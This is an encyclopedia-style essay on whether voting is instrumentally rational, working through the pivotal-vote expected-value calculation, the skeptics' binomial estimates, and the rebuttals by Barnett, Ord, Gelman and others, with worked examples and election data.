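# The instrumental rationality of voting: the pivotal-vote calculation and the aim of a narrow win

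## The pivotal-vote calculation

In an electorate of thousands or millions, a single ballot almost never changes the winner, while casting it always takes some time and trouble. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have therefore long asked whether it makes sense to vote in order to affect the result. Most multiply the chance that a vote will change the result by the value of that change, then subtract the burden of voting. Some conclude that voting is pointless as a way of influencing an election, and others that it is often well worth the trouble. A third group objects to the calculation itself, either because it treats each voter as deciding alone or because it assigns no value to a vote that only makes a win bigger.

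The calculation covers voting as a means of changing the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) lists other reasons people vote, including to express loyalty to a side, to enjoy taking part, and to fulfill a duty. Any of these could make voting reasonable for someone certain that their ballot won't affect the result.

### Means, ends and expected value

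Instrumental rationality consists in adopting suitable means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). The economist Anthony Downs built the modern theory of voting on this idea in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), where he applied the word "rational" only to means, never to ends. In his example, a monk whose goal is mystical contemplation is rational, in the economist's sense, when he purges his mind of logical thought.

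Downs also assumed that elections exist to select a government, so his model treats only behavior aimed at that selection as rational. He imagined a man who prefers party A but votes for party B because his wife has a tantrum whenever he does not. The man's choice may be sensible in his personal life, but Downs classed the vote as irrational because it uses a political device for a nonpolitical purpose.

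None of this requires the voter to be selfish. A voter who wants the better candidate to win for everyone's sake can make the same calculation as one who wants a tax cut. Downs left room for altruism because people often benefit greatly from being charitable. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, go further and argue that rationality and selfishness have no logical connection, although economists have usually assumed them together.

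Because voters do not know how an election will turn out, they also need a way to value uncertain results. The usual way is to calculate the expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1 in 20 chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $5, so it is worth buying at $3 but not at $8. The general theory replaces dollars with "utility", a measure of how much the chooser cares about each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximizing expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though it has rivals.

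### When one vote changes the result

In an invented election for the chair of a small club, the candidates are A and B, and a coin toss settles a tie. A's victory is worth $1,000 to one member, and voting costs her $10 in time and bus fare. Either ten or eleven other members will vote. The table shows how her choice affects the result when their votes are tied or nearly tied.

| Other votes (A–B) | If she abstains | If she votes for A | If she votes for B | Gain from voting A over abstaining | Gain from voting A over voting B |
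|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | A wins | A wins | A wins | $0 | $0 |
| 6–5 | A wins | A wins | Tie | $0 | $500 |
| 5–5 | Tie | A wins | B wins | $500 | $1,000 |
| 5–6 | B wins | Tie | B wins | $500 | $500 |
| 4–6 | B wins | B wins | B wins | $0 | $0 |

If the other votes are two or more apart, as in 9–1 or 2–8, she can't change the result however she votes. If the others are tied, her vote for A breaks the tie, and if A is one behind, it makes a tie. In both cases her vote is pivotal, or decisive, meaning that it changes the result. If A is already one ahead, a vote for A doesn't change the result, although a vote for B would have made a tie.

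She does not know which row she is in, so she has to weight each row by its probability. If exactly ten others will vote and she puts the chance of a 5–5 split at 1 in 10, voting for A has an expected gain of $50 over staying at home. Subtracting the $10 cost leaves $40, so on this calculation she should vote.

### The factor of one half

If the other votes are tied, her vote for A gains $500 rather than the full $1,000, because abstaining would leave the election to a coin toss, and an even chance of $1,000 is already worth $500. If A is one vote behind, her vote creates a tie and raises the expected value from zero to $500. In either case, a pivotal vote is worth $500 more than abstaining, which is half the difference in value between the candidates.

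Authors do their bookkeeping for this half in different places, which can make their formulas look inconsistent. The philosopher Zach Barnett puts it in the payoff. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, calls a vote decisive whenever it breaks or causes a tie, and holds that voting is rational if

½ × B × d > c

where B is the net benefit to society of having the better candidate in charge, d is the chance of a decisive vote and c is the cost of voting. The economist Dan Usher puts the half in the probability instead. For Usher (2011), in *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, a vote is pivotal only if the candidate wins with it and would have lost without it. When the others are tied, this happens only if the coin would have fallen for the rival. When the candidate is one behind, it happens only if the coin falls the right way after the vote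 has made a tie. Either way the chance is half that of the close split itself, and Usher multiplies it by the whole of B. Edlin and colleagues do the same. For the club member, Barnett's method gives 1/10 × $500 and Usher's gives 1/20 × $1,000. Both come to $50.

A difference appears when the alternative to voting for A is voting for B, the comparison in the last column of the table. In a tie, the whole $1,000 is then at stake. The philosopher Toby Ord uses this comparison in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, writing that when the other votes are tied, "which way you vote decides the election". With an odd number of other voters, no tie is possible, and Ord describes a vote in a one-apart split as "worth half an election". But A can be either one ahead or one behind, so the voter is about twice as likely to face such a split as to face a tie among an even number of other voters. If the club member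 gives 6–5 and 5–6 a chance of 1 in 10 each, the gain over voting for B is $50 + $50, the same $100 that a 1 in 10 chance of a 5–5 split yields.

The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to go out and vote is comparing voting with abstaining, and should use half the difference. The whole difference applies to someone already in the polling booth, who has made the trip and is choosing between candidates. For the same reason, a campaign gains twice as much by converting one of its rival's voters as by turning out one supporter who would have stayed at home.

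When a large election is very close, it usually goes to a recount rather than a coin toss, and the result may depend on which ballots officials accept. Ord argues that this barely changes the calculation, as do Edlin and colleagues. Each extra vote within a range of close counts slightly improves the candidate's chances of getting, avoiding or winning a recount. Added up across that range, these small improvements give a vote about the same expected effect as if one vote decided the election at an exact tie.

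### The formula and its terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on voting gives the general form. For a voter whose only goal is to change the outcome between candidates D and R, and who prefers D, the expected value of voting is

p × [V(D) − V(R)] − C

Here p is the probability that the vote is decisive, V(D) − V(R) is the difference in expected value between the two candidates, and C is the cost of voting. The formula has no factor of one half, so when voting is compared with abstaining, p must include that factor, as it does in Usher's version.

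C is the opportunity cost of voting. It includes the value of whatever else the voter could have done with the time, such as paid work or volunteering at a soup kitchen. A fuller count also includes the effort of learning about the candidates. Edlin and colleagues subtract any direct pleasure in voting from C, which makes C negative for some people. Those people should vote whatever p is.

The difference between the candidates is harder to measure. Putting it in dollars is a simplification, and a contentious one if the candidates differ in, for example, how many lives they would lose in a war. The voter also has to estimate what each candidate would do in office, and may get this wrong. Even if the difference is huge, the voter still needs to know p, the probability that her vote would be decisive. In the encyclopedia's example, Sally correctly believes that D would do a trillion dollars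 more good than R, but this alone does not show that her vote is worth casting, just as the size of a lottery jackpot does not show that a ticket is worth buying.

The value of p depends entirely on how the other votes might fall, and published estimates for large elections differ enormously. Usher points out that p is in one sense the same for everyone, because an extra vote for a party has the same effect no matter who casts it. A voter must therefore assign everyone else's vote the same chance of being pivotal as her own. People may still disagree about the value of p because they have different information about the electorate.

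Setting the expected value to zero gives the break-even chance of swinging the election. In Usher's example, voting costs $20 and a win is worth $10,000 to the voter, so that chance has to exceed 20/10,000, or 1 in 500. Since his p includes the factor of one half, the chance of a tie among the other voters has to exceed 1 in 250.

The formula leaves out the possibility, noted in the encyclopedia, that one person's vote will encourage others to vote or slightly influence which candidates and platforms the parties put forward. It also leaves out the margin of victory, since V(D) − V(R) is the same whether D wins by one vote or by a million. Once D has enough votes to win, the calculation therefore gives any further vote for D a value of zero.

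### Origins

In 1957, Downs supplied the middle term, the ["expected party differential"](#). It is the benefit a citizen expects if one party governs during the coming period, minus the benefit they expect if the other does.

A citizen in Downs's model supports the incumbents if the figure is positive, supports the opposition if it is negative, and abstains if it is zero. Downs also saw that a citizen had to discount this figure heavily. The OpenStax textbook chapter *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* quotes his remark that the rational citizen "realizes that his vote has almost no chance of influencing the outcome".

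The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave the calculation its familiar shape in a 1968 article, "A Theory of the Calculus of Voting". In Usher's notation, their condition for voting is

pB + D > C

where B is the personal benefit if the preferred party wins and D, no longer a candidate, is the value the voter places on voting as a duty. Without D, this is the pivotal-vote calculation. A retrospective on the article, *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), explains that the duty term was not the original point. Riker and Ordeshook had wanted to show that people respond logically to how competitive an election is. Adding D brought the complaint that they had made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology. Downs had tried to avoid that trap when he restricted the ends that count, since almost any act looks rational if the theorist may add a taste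 for performing it.

### Holding the other votes fixed

Each row of the club table holds the other members' votes fixed while one member's choice varies. This assumes causal decision theory, which judges an act by its expected effects and holds fixed only what the act does not influence. If her choice has no effect on how the others vote, their votes stay fixed even if her choice is correlated with theirs.

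According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one. Suppose the club member notices that people who think as she does tend to vote whenever she does. If her voting does not cause theirs, the standard calculation leaves their votes out of the value of hers, whereas evidential and logical decision theory can take the connection into account.

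### Two senses of aiming for a narrow win

Critics sometimes say that a voter who follows this calculation is aiming for a narrow win. The phrase can mean two things.

The charge can be a claim about where the value of a vote comes from, and in that sense it is true. All of the club member's $50 comes from the 5–5 row, because a vote can change the winner only where the result is as close as it can be. This does not mean that she prefers a close result. A's victory is worth $1,000 to her at 10–0 just as it is at 6–5.

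A group can also aim for a narrow win by sending only as many voters as it needs. Suppose 100 people support A, B is certain to get exactly 40 votes, and each vote costs $10 to cast. Forty-one supporters can elect A for $410, while sending all 100 would cost $1,000 and elect the same candidate. An organizer who cared only about the winner and the cost would therefore send 41 voters, a bare majority.

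The fact about where value comes from does not by itself imply that a group will behave this way. Suppose the same 100 supporters have no organizer and do not know how many people on either side will turn out. Each values a win at $1,000 and puts the chance of casting a pivotal vote at 1 in 20. Each then expects a gain of $25 for a cost of $10, so all 100 follow the calculation and vote, and A wins by 60 votes. The individual calculation leads to a bare majority only with further assumptions about what the supporters know of each other's plans and how they settle who will stay home.

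## The case that one vote is not worth casting

### The self-interested voter

The skeptics' simplest argument concerns a voter who cares only about her own finances. Suppose she will pay $1,000 less in tax if her presidential candidate wins. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated that in the four states where a vote was most likely to decide the 2008 US presidential election, its chance of doing so was about 1 in 10 million. Even at those odds, her vote is worth $1,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or a hundredth of a cent. If voting costs her $10, she would need to gain $100 million from the result to break even. The average American's chance was about 1 in 60 million, which raises the required gain to $600 million.

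Smaller electorates improve the odds, but usually not by enough. Usher imagines a constituency with a million other voters, where the left party is equally likely to get any number of votes between 48% and 52% of the total. One of those 40,000 possible counts is a tie, so by his definition a vote for the left party has a 1 in 80,000 chance of being pivotal. A supporter who would gain $10,000 from a win can expect 12.5 cents from a vote that costs $20. Voting would pay only for someone with at least $1.6 million at stake.

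In a 2022 Econlib post, Pierre Lemieux concludes that anyone who votes to influence more than a small committee "must suffer from cognitive limitation or love gambling". He grants that 1 in 60 million is about five times better than the odds of a Powerball jackpot. But people sometimes win the jackpot, whereas no single voter has ever decided a presidential election.

Yet more than 100 million Americans vote for president. Economists call this mismatch between the theory and the turnout the paradox of voting.

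### Adding a sense of duty

Riker and Ordeshook's answer was the duty term D in their condition pB + D > C. For the voter with the $1,000 tax cut, pB is $0.0001 and C is $10, so she will vote only if doing her duty is worth more than $9.9999 to her. The complaint about tautology arises because, whether someone votes or stays home, D can be given a value that fits the choice.

Riker and Ordeshook had anticipated the complaint. In a note to their 1968 article, they accepted that if rationality only means choosing what one prefers, almost all behavior is rational and the assumption is close to a tautology. They thought the assumption was still informative because it implies that people calculate and that others can understand their calculations. They also denied that a theorist can declare some goals rational and others not, as Downs had done. The 2006 retrospective, *A Theory of the Calculus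 of Voting*, compares duty with hunger, which is just as private a motive, though hardly anyone objects to it as an explanation for entering a restaurant.

But an observer can check whether someone is hungry without waiting to see if she enters the restaurant, and the defense works only if duty can also be measured separately from voting. Riker and Ordeshook tried to do this using a University of Michigan survey with four questions about duty. They sorted respondents by the strength of their sense of duty and predicted that, among people with a similar sense of duty, those who cared who won or expected a close race would vote more often. This prediction could have failed, so the theory was testable, although the retrospective calls the data weak.

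A skeptic can accept all of this. Someone who votes out of duty has a reason to vote, but that reason has nothing to do with changing the result, since it is just as strong when her candidate is 40 points ahead.

### Voting as expression

In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky offered another explanation, the expressive theory, which holds that people vote to show which side they are on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to wearing a band's T-shirt at a concert. In *Your Vote Doesn't Count*, Mangu-Ward (2012) compares it to cheering at a football game in team colors, which fans do without expecting their own voices to change the score. She also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's suggestion that, because ballots are secret, voting is more like cheering alone in front of the television.

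The low chance of being pivotal means that this kind of expression carries little expected loss. Suppose a well-off voter would lose $1,000 from a tax increase but likes to think of herself as generous. Giving the money away would cost her the full $1,000, but voting for the tax, at odds of 1 in 10 million, costs her a hundredth of a cent in expected tax, so even a slight pleasure in voting generously outweighs it. Voters can also express reckless opinions at little risk. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob wants to seem tough, so he supports a militarist whose policies would be disastrous for him. He risks little because his vote will almost certainly not bring those policies about.

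The theory lets skeptics explain high turnout without giving up their calculation. It does not show that votes have no effect, because an act can be both expressive and instrumental, as Mangu-Ward notes.

### The public-spirited voter

So far the voter has counted only her own gains. If a better president would bring 300 million people $100 each, a voter who cares about all of them has $30 billion at stake, and even a tiny chance of securing it might be worth a trip to the polls. The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) that the trip is not worth it for this voter either.

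In Brennan's example, which seems generous to Mangu-Ward, one candidate's victory would add a quarter of one percent to US economic output for a year, or about $33 billion. The election has 122,293,322 voters, the same number as the 2004 presidential election, and each voter has a 50.5% chance of voting for the better candidate. Brennan put the expected value of a vote for that candidate at $4.77 × 10^-2650. According to Mangu-Ward, an extra hour of sleep would be a better use of Election Day even if the victory were worth 1,000 times as much.

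### The chance of a tie

Brennan's figure comes from the binomial model, which treats each vote as an independent toss of a coin with the same known bias. In a committee of three, if the other two members each vote by tossing a fair coin, their votes can form four equally likely patterns: AA, AB, BA and BB. Two of these are ties, so the chance of a tie is 1/2. With four other members, 6 of the 16 patterns are ties, and the chance falls to 3/8.

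For a larger electorate, let N be the number of other voters, which has to be even for a tie, and let p be each one's chance of voting for A. Any particular pattern with N/2 votes on each side has probability p^(N/2) × (1 − p)^(N/2). The number of such patterns is N! / [(N/2)!]², where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. Multiplying the two gives

chance of a tie = N! / [(N/2)!]² × [p(1 − p)]^(N/2)

Factorials of numbers in the millions are unwieldy, so Usher uses Stirling's approximation, n! ≈ √(2πn) × (n/e)^n. This turns the number of patterns into √(2/(πN)) × 2^N. Since 2^N is the same as 4^(N/2), the formula becomes

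chance of a tie ≈ √(2/(πN)) × [4p(1 − p)]^(N/2)

If p is exactly 1/2, the expression in square brackets equals 1, leaving only the square root. With a million other voters, the chance of a tie is then about 1 in 1,250. Someone who pays $20 to vote would need about $50,000 at stake to break even, which is high but not absurd.

If p is anything else, the bracket is less than 1, and the formula raises it to an enormous power. At p = 0.505, the bracket is 0.9999 and the power in Brennan's electorate is about 61 million, so the result is about 2 × 10^-2656. The table gives results for his electorate at several values of p. The last column is the chance of a tie multiplied by half of $33 billion, because the alternative is to abstain.

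| Each voter's chance of backing the better candidate | Expected lead in votes | Chance of a tie | Value of one more vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 in 13,860 | $1.19 million |
| 50.01% | 24,459 | 1 in 160,000 | $103,000 |
| 50.1% | 244,587 | 4.3 × 10^-111 | $7.1 × 10^-101 |
| 50.5% | 1,222,933 | 1.4 × 10^-2660 | $2.4 × 10^-2650 |

Brennan's published figure is twice the last entry because he multiplied by the full $33 billion. That difference hardly matters next to the effect of p, since changing p by half a percentage point cuts the value of the same vote from more than a million dollars to practically nothing.

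### Why the binomial model fails

The value changes so sharply because chance variations almost entirely cancel out over so many independent tosses. In Brennan's election, the standard deviation of a candidate's vote, a measure of its spread, is about 5,500 votes out of 122 million, or less than 0.005%. The leading candidate's expected total is about 611,000 votes above the halfway mark, or some 111 standard deviations.

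An upset is therefore practically impossible in the model. Barnett calculates that the trailing candidate's chance of winning or tying is less than 8.84 × 10^-2653, which is about as likely as winning a one-in-a-million lottery 442 times in a row. Even with 500,000 voters, a candidate with 49.5% support would have a chance of less than one in a trillion. People who follow elections would not believe those odds for a candidate who trails by a single point.

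The mistake is to treat p, the expected vote share, as known. Ellenberg made this objection in *Vote!* to the economist Steven Landsburg, who had used the same model. A voter should certainly vote if she knows that p is exactly 1/2 and would be foolish to vote if she knows that it is 0.51, but no voter knows p. A poll of 704 people, the size of one that Ellenberg discusses, has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, which is about 400 times the spread in vote share under the binomial model of Brennan's election. A scandal or a recession after the poll may also move millions of voters in the same direction.

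Ord adds that the example begs the question, because Brennan in effect assumes that the election will be close but not tied and then finds that a tie is extremely unlikely. Ord also cites a 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, with 2,461,708 voters, in which a single vote in one province decided control of the upper house. One case can't show how often such results occur, and a defender of the model could reply that p must have been very near 1/2 in that province. But the defender would then have to admit that p can be very near 1/2, a possibility that Brennan's example excludes.

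### A coin of unknown bias

A voter who does not know p can spread her belief over many possible values of it. Suppose she has no information about the candidates and thinks that every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her chance of a tie is then the average of the binomial chance over all those values:

∫₀¹ N! / [(N/2)!]² × p^(N/2) × (1 − p)^(N/2) dp = 1/(N + 1)

This follows from a standard integral, but it can also be shown without calculus. Suppose N + 1 darts land at random along a line from 0 to 1, and the position of the first sets p. Each of the other N darts represents a voter, who votes for A if the dart lands to the left of the first, which happens with probability p. Because all the darts land in the same random way, the first is equally likely to be the leftmost, the second from the left, and so on to the rightmost. A's total is therefore equally likely to be any whole number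 from 0 to N, and only one of those N + 1 totals is a tie.

In Brennan's electorate, the chance of a tie is now 1 in 122,293,323, and a vote for the $33 billion candidate is worth about $135.

Treating every value of p as equally likely is too vague for a real election, since it makes 3% support as likely as 50%. Pruss (2024) sets up the same average for a voter whose polling data limit p to a range that includes 1/2. In a large electorate, almost all of the chance of a tie comes from values of p very close to 1/2, so excluding distant values raises that chance by making the close values more probable. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 48.5% to 52.5%, the chance of a tie is 25 times higher than before, about 1 in 4.9 million, and the vote is worth about $3,400.

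More generally, the chance of a tie in a large electorate is about f/N, where f is the probability density of p at 1/2. If the belief about p is spread evenly over a range that includes 1/2, f is 1 divided by the width of the range, so a width of 0.04 gives an f of 25. I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer set out this approach in "Estimating the Efficacy of a Vote" (1975). Chamberlain and Rothschild showed in "A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote" (1981) that when p is uncertain, the chance is inversely proportional to the size of the electorate rather than falling exponentially. Many later researchers still treated p as known. In "The Probability of Being Decisive" (1999), Fischer complained that they had almost forgotten Good and Mayer's work and that their own method could be wrong by a factor of more than 10^100.

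Very little doubt is enough to overturn Brennan's figure. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that p is exactly 0.505 and gives the remaining 0.1% to the coin whose bias could be anything. The first possibility adds practically nothing to the value of her vote, while the second adds a thousandth of $135, or about 13 cents. This may not be enough to persuade her to vote, but it is more than 2,600 orders of magnitude above Brennan's estimate.

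However, uncertainty raises the chance of a tie only if it includes the possibility of an even split. In an electorate this large, a voter who could rule out every p below 50.2% would again have a negligible chance of breaking a tie. The disagreement is therefore about how confidently anyone can rule out an even split before the votes are counted.

### Brennan's reply and later view

When Mangu-Ward repeated Brennan's figure in 2012, the statistician Andrew Gelman answered in Washington Monthly that "any model that gives numbers like that is a bad model". Brennan replied in *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012), on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, that most papers on the subject used binomial methods, that Gelman seemed to be in the minority, and that he had not seen Gelman explain where the others went wrong.

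Brennan had a point, because one cannot tell from an absurd-looking number which assumption produced it. But Fischer had already published the explanation in 1999, and Brennan's own post mentions that Fischer thought the formula's results too low. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx had also criticized the coin-toss model in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (2002), noting that its spread of vote shares shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters, and that more general models behave differently. The number of papers that use a method is weak evidence for it when they share the disputed assumption.

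Brennan also wrote that he did not consider voting irrational and had little stake in the answer. He argues in his book that citizens have no duty to vote, but that those who do vote have a duty to vote well. If single votes matter more than he had supposed, the first claim becomes harder to defend and the second easier.

Brennan's position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has become more conditional. Barnett quotes an earlier version of the entry, in which Brennan wrote that for most voters in most elections, the expected costs of voting to change the outcome exceed the benefits "by many orders of magnitude". Since its revision in February 2025, the entry has presented the binomial result alongside more optimistic estimates, and it now treats the rationality of voting to change the outcome as dependent on how close the election is and how much the candidates differ. But a later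 passage still calls such voting irrational, or rational only in unusual circumstances or for a small subset of voters. Brennan also warns that the more good a vote can do, the more harm it can do if the voter picks the wrong candidate.

### What remains of the skeptical case

Even with the model corrected, a vote is worth almost nothing to a self-interested voter. If p in Brennan's electorate may lie anywhere from 48.5% to 52.5%, the chance that her vote changes the winner is half of 1 in 4.9 million, or about 1 in 9.8 million. That is almost the same as the estimate for the closest states in 2008, so with a $1,000 tax cut at stake, her vote is still worth about a hundredth of a cent to her. A larger electorate reduces her chance of being pivotal without increasing her tax cut, whereas the benefit to the public can grow with the population. Barnett, who defends voting, agrees that it would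 rarely be rational for someone wholly self-interested.

The exceptions are mostly in small electorates. In a town with 1,000 other voters, where p may be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the chance of a pivotal vote is about 1 in 400. A homeowner who would gain $10,000 if their side won has an expected gain of $25 from voting, which is more than the cost of a $10 trip to the polls.

Public-spirited voters in safe seats may have little reason to vote either, since they have good evidence that p is not near 1/2. Consider a district with 100,000 other voters, where the better candidate's victory is worth $100 million to the public. If a forecast gives each of two candidates 50% of the vote, with a standard error of 3 points and a bell-shaped distribution, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 7,500 and a vote is worth about $6,600. If the forecast gives one candidate 65% with the same error, the chance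 falls to about 1 in 2 billion and a vote is worth 2.5 cents. Real forecasts miss badly more often than a bell curve implies, so 2.5 cents is probably too low, but the true value would have to be 400 times higher to justify a $10 trip to the polls.

In a presidential election, a vote in a safe state is also unlikely to matter even if it decides the state. Ord gives the example of California, which votes heavily Democratic. If California ever came down to one vote, the rest of the country would probably have swung so far toward the Republicans that the state's electoral votes no longer mattered. *Some Very Good Reasons Not to Vote* (Powell and Burrus, 2016), citing Gelman, Silver and Edlin, puts the chance of a Republican in California deciding the 2008 election at 1 in a billion. That is far too small to justify voting out of self-interest, but its value to a public-spirited voter depends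 on the stakes. With Brennan's $33 billion at stake, the chance is still worth $33.

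## The case that one vote can be worth its cost

### Small chances and large stakes

For a voter who cares about everyone the result affects, a larger electorate doesn't necessarily make a vote less valuable. If a country's population doubles, the chance that one vote is pivotal roughly halves, but the number of people who gain from a better government doubles. The philosopher Derek Parfit sketched a defense of voting along these lines in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

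Edlin and colleagues turned the idea into a model, in which a win for the better candidate is worth

B = B_self + α × N × B_soc

Here B_self is the voter's personal gain, N is the number of people the election affects, and B_soc is the average gain to each of them. The factor α measures how much she cares about a stranger's gain compared with her own, so it is zero for a wholly selfish voter. The chance that her vote changes the winner is K/n, where n is the number of votes cast and K is higher in closer races. Multiplying the two and subtracting the cost of voting, c, gives

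K × B_self/n + K × α × B_soc × N/n − c

As the electorate grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, but the second stays about the same because N/n depends only on the share of the population that votes.

In their example, each candidate expects between 47% and 53% of the vote, so the lead could be up to 6 points either way. With n voters, the chance that one more vote changes the winner is then 1/(0.12n). If a third of the population N votes and the better candidate is worth $10 to the average person, a vote is worth $10 × N/(0.12 × N/3), or $250, whatever the size of the country. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at ten cents would still value the vote at $25.

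The model also predicts how people will vote. In a large electorate, nearly all of a vote's value comes from its effect on others, so even a mostly selfish person who votes should pick the candidate she thinks is best for the public. Edlin and colleagues cite the 2001 British Election Study, in which 66% of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for groups such as pensioners and the disabled, but only 25% thought it was a good way to get benefits for themselves and their families. People may exaggerate their generosity in surveys, but these answers make it plausible that many voters have an α above zero.

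### Barnett's two conditions

Barnett reduces the argument to two conditions. He assumes that every citizen votes, so N is the number of both citizens and voters. If b is the average benefit per citizen of electing the better candidate, the total benefit, B, is b × N. The stakes condition is that the average benefit is more than twice the cost of voting, or b > 2c. The chances condition is that the probability of a decisive vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens, or d ≥ 1/N.

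Together they guarantee that the expected benefit of voting, which is ½ × B × d in Barnett's bookkeeping, exceeds the cost:

½ × B × d = ½ × b × N × d ≥ ½ × b > c

The chances condition gives the first inequality and the stakes condition gives the second. If a vote costs $10 to cast, an average benefit of just over $20 per citizen is enough to make it worth casting, whether in a town or in a nation of 300 million.

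National governments can easily make a difference of that size. Barnett cites estimates that the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost $1.4 trillion to $3.5 trillion, or more than $4,000 per citizen. The federal government also collects about $10,000 per citizen in taxes each year, so a president who spent it 5% more efficiently would be worth $500 to each citizen. But Barnett doesn't claim that the stakes condition always holds. Two candidates may have similar platforms, or one may help rural voters about as much as the other would help urban ones.

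### Two lower bounds on the chance of a tie

The chances condition looks less plausible, and under the binomial model it fails in almost every election that is not exactly balanced. Barnett and Ord independently found ways to test it without modeling individual voters. Both start from the chance of an upset, which people who follow an election can estimate much more easily than the chance of a tie.

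Suppose that an even number of other people, n, will vote, and let u be the chance of an upset. Ord assumes only that the probability distribution over the leading candidate's vote share has a single peak. The peak can't be on both sides of 50%, so on at least one side the probabilities never fall as the count moves toward a tie. That side contains either all the underdog's wins, with total probability u, or all the favorite's wins, which are at least as probable. It has n/2 possible counts, and none of them is more likely than a tie. If a tie had a probability below u ÷ (n/2), so would every count on that side, and together they could not add up to u. Therefore

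chance of a tie ≥ 2u/n

Barnett gets a higher bound from two different assumptions. The first, partial unimodality, is that the leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share. The second, narrow upsets, is that if she fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that she finishes within ten percentage points of her rival, which means with 45% to 50% of the vote. The chance that she lands in that band is then at least u/2. The band contains n/20 possible counts, including the tie, and the tie is at least as likely as any of the others. So

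chance of a tie ≥ (u/2) ÷ (n/20) = 10u/n

This is slightly more than 10u/N, since N also includes the voter herself. So a 10% chance of an upset is enough to satisfy the chances condition.

Barnett's bound is five times Ord's because Barnett assumes that an upset has a 50% chance of falling within the closest tenth of the underdog's possible wins, while Ord allows that upsets may be spread evenly up to a unanimous vote for the underdog. Barnett checked the assumption against US Senate races from 2010 to 2018. The polling leader lost 12 of them, and the margin exceeded ten points only in Kansas in 2014.

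Barnett and Ord also treat ties differently. Barnett's u includes the chance of a tie among the other voters, while Ord's is the chance that the underdog wins, but this difference hardly matters in a large electorate. The values below count half of B for a tie, as Barnett does, whereas Ord counts all of it.

The table uses the example of a state with a million other voters, where the underdog has a 20% chance of winning and the better candidate's victory is worth $100 to each citizen, or $100 million in all. It compares the two bounds with a bell-shaped forecast that has a standard error of 3 points and gives the underdog the same 20% chance.

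| Method | Chance of a tie | Value of voting over abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's bound | At least 1 in 2.5 million | At least $20 |
| Barnett's bound | At least 1 in 500,000 | At least $100 |
| Bell-shaped forecast | About 1 in 107,000 | About $467 |

A $10 trip to the polls is worthwhile by all three figures. If the underdog's chance were only 1%, the bounds would fall to $1 and $5, too little to justify the trip, but the vote would still be worth about $44 under the bell-shaped forecast.

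Ord points out that his bound also constrains a voter's beliefs. Someone who gives the underdog a 10% chance of winning must, to be consistent, give a tie at least a 1 in 5n chance. A skeptic who accepts the assumption of a single peak therefore can't regard a race as open and also treat a tie as practically impossible.

### Estimates from real elections

The bounds are deliberately cautious, and forecasts usually give higher figures. No presidential election has ever come down to one vote, but *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) showed that forecasting models can still be used to estimate the chance of it happening. The paper put that chance at about 1 in 10 million for close presidential elections and far lower for landslide years such as 1964, 1972 and 1984.

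For the 2008 election, Gelman and colleagues estimated the chance that one vote would decide the outcome. They multiplied the chance that a state's electoral votes would be needed to win by the chance that the state would be tied if so. The result was about 1 in 10 million in four states (New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado). The national average was 1 in 60 million, about twice 1/n, where n is the roughly 131 million people who voted.

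The odds were better in the 2024 election. *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024) uses a simulation by the forecaster Nate Silver in which Kamala Harris won 47.7% of the time. Adding one percentage point to her margin in Pennsylvania, or about 68,000 votes, raised this to 49.6%. Dividing that gain, roughly 2 percentage points, by 68,000 gives each extra vote a 1 in 3.4 million chance of changing the president. The chance was about 1 in 6 million for a typical vote in the seven swing states and 1 in 28 million for the average American vote. If the better candidate was worth $33 billion to the country, a vote in Pennsylvania was worth about $9,700 and the average vote about $1,200.

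These estimates date from the end of the summer. A week before the election, when Pennsylvania was still close and opinion had less time to change, Neyman's estimate for the state was about 1 in a million. A post on Gelman's blog that week, *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing* (2024), allows a rough check on the national average. It equates one percentage point of vote share with about 25 percentage points of win probability. In an election with 155 million votes, a candidate needs about 3.1 million extra votes to gain that point, so each extra vote raises the candidate's chance of winning by about 1 in 12 million.

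Neyman also warns against estimating a vote's value from past margins. Joe Biden won in 2020 by a combined 42,918 votes in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, which might suggest that a swing-state vote has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of being pivotal. But Neyman gave the 2024 election only a 20% to 25% chance of being that close, and nobody knew in advance which states would decide it. In 2020 a campaigner would probably have gone to Pennsylvania rather than any of those three states.

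Mulligan and Hunter (2003) used actual results from smaller elections in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*. They found that one in 89,000 votes in US congressional elections, and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections, was cast for a candidate who tied or won by one vote. They also found that one-vote margins are less common in larger elections, which is consistent with the 1/N argument. Because exact ties are so rare, other researchers get more cases by counting every election within, say, 100 votes as a hundredth of a decisive one.

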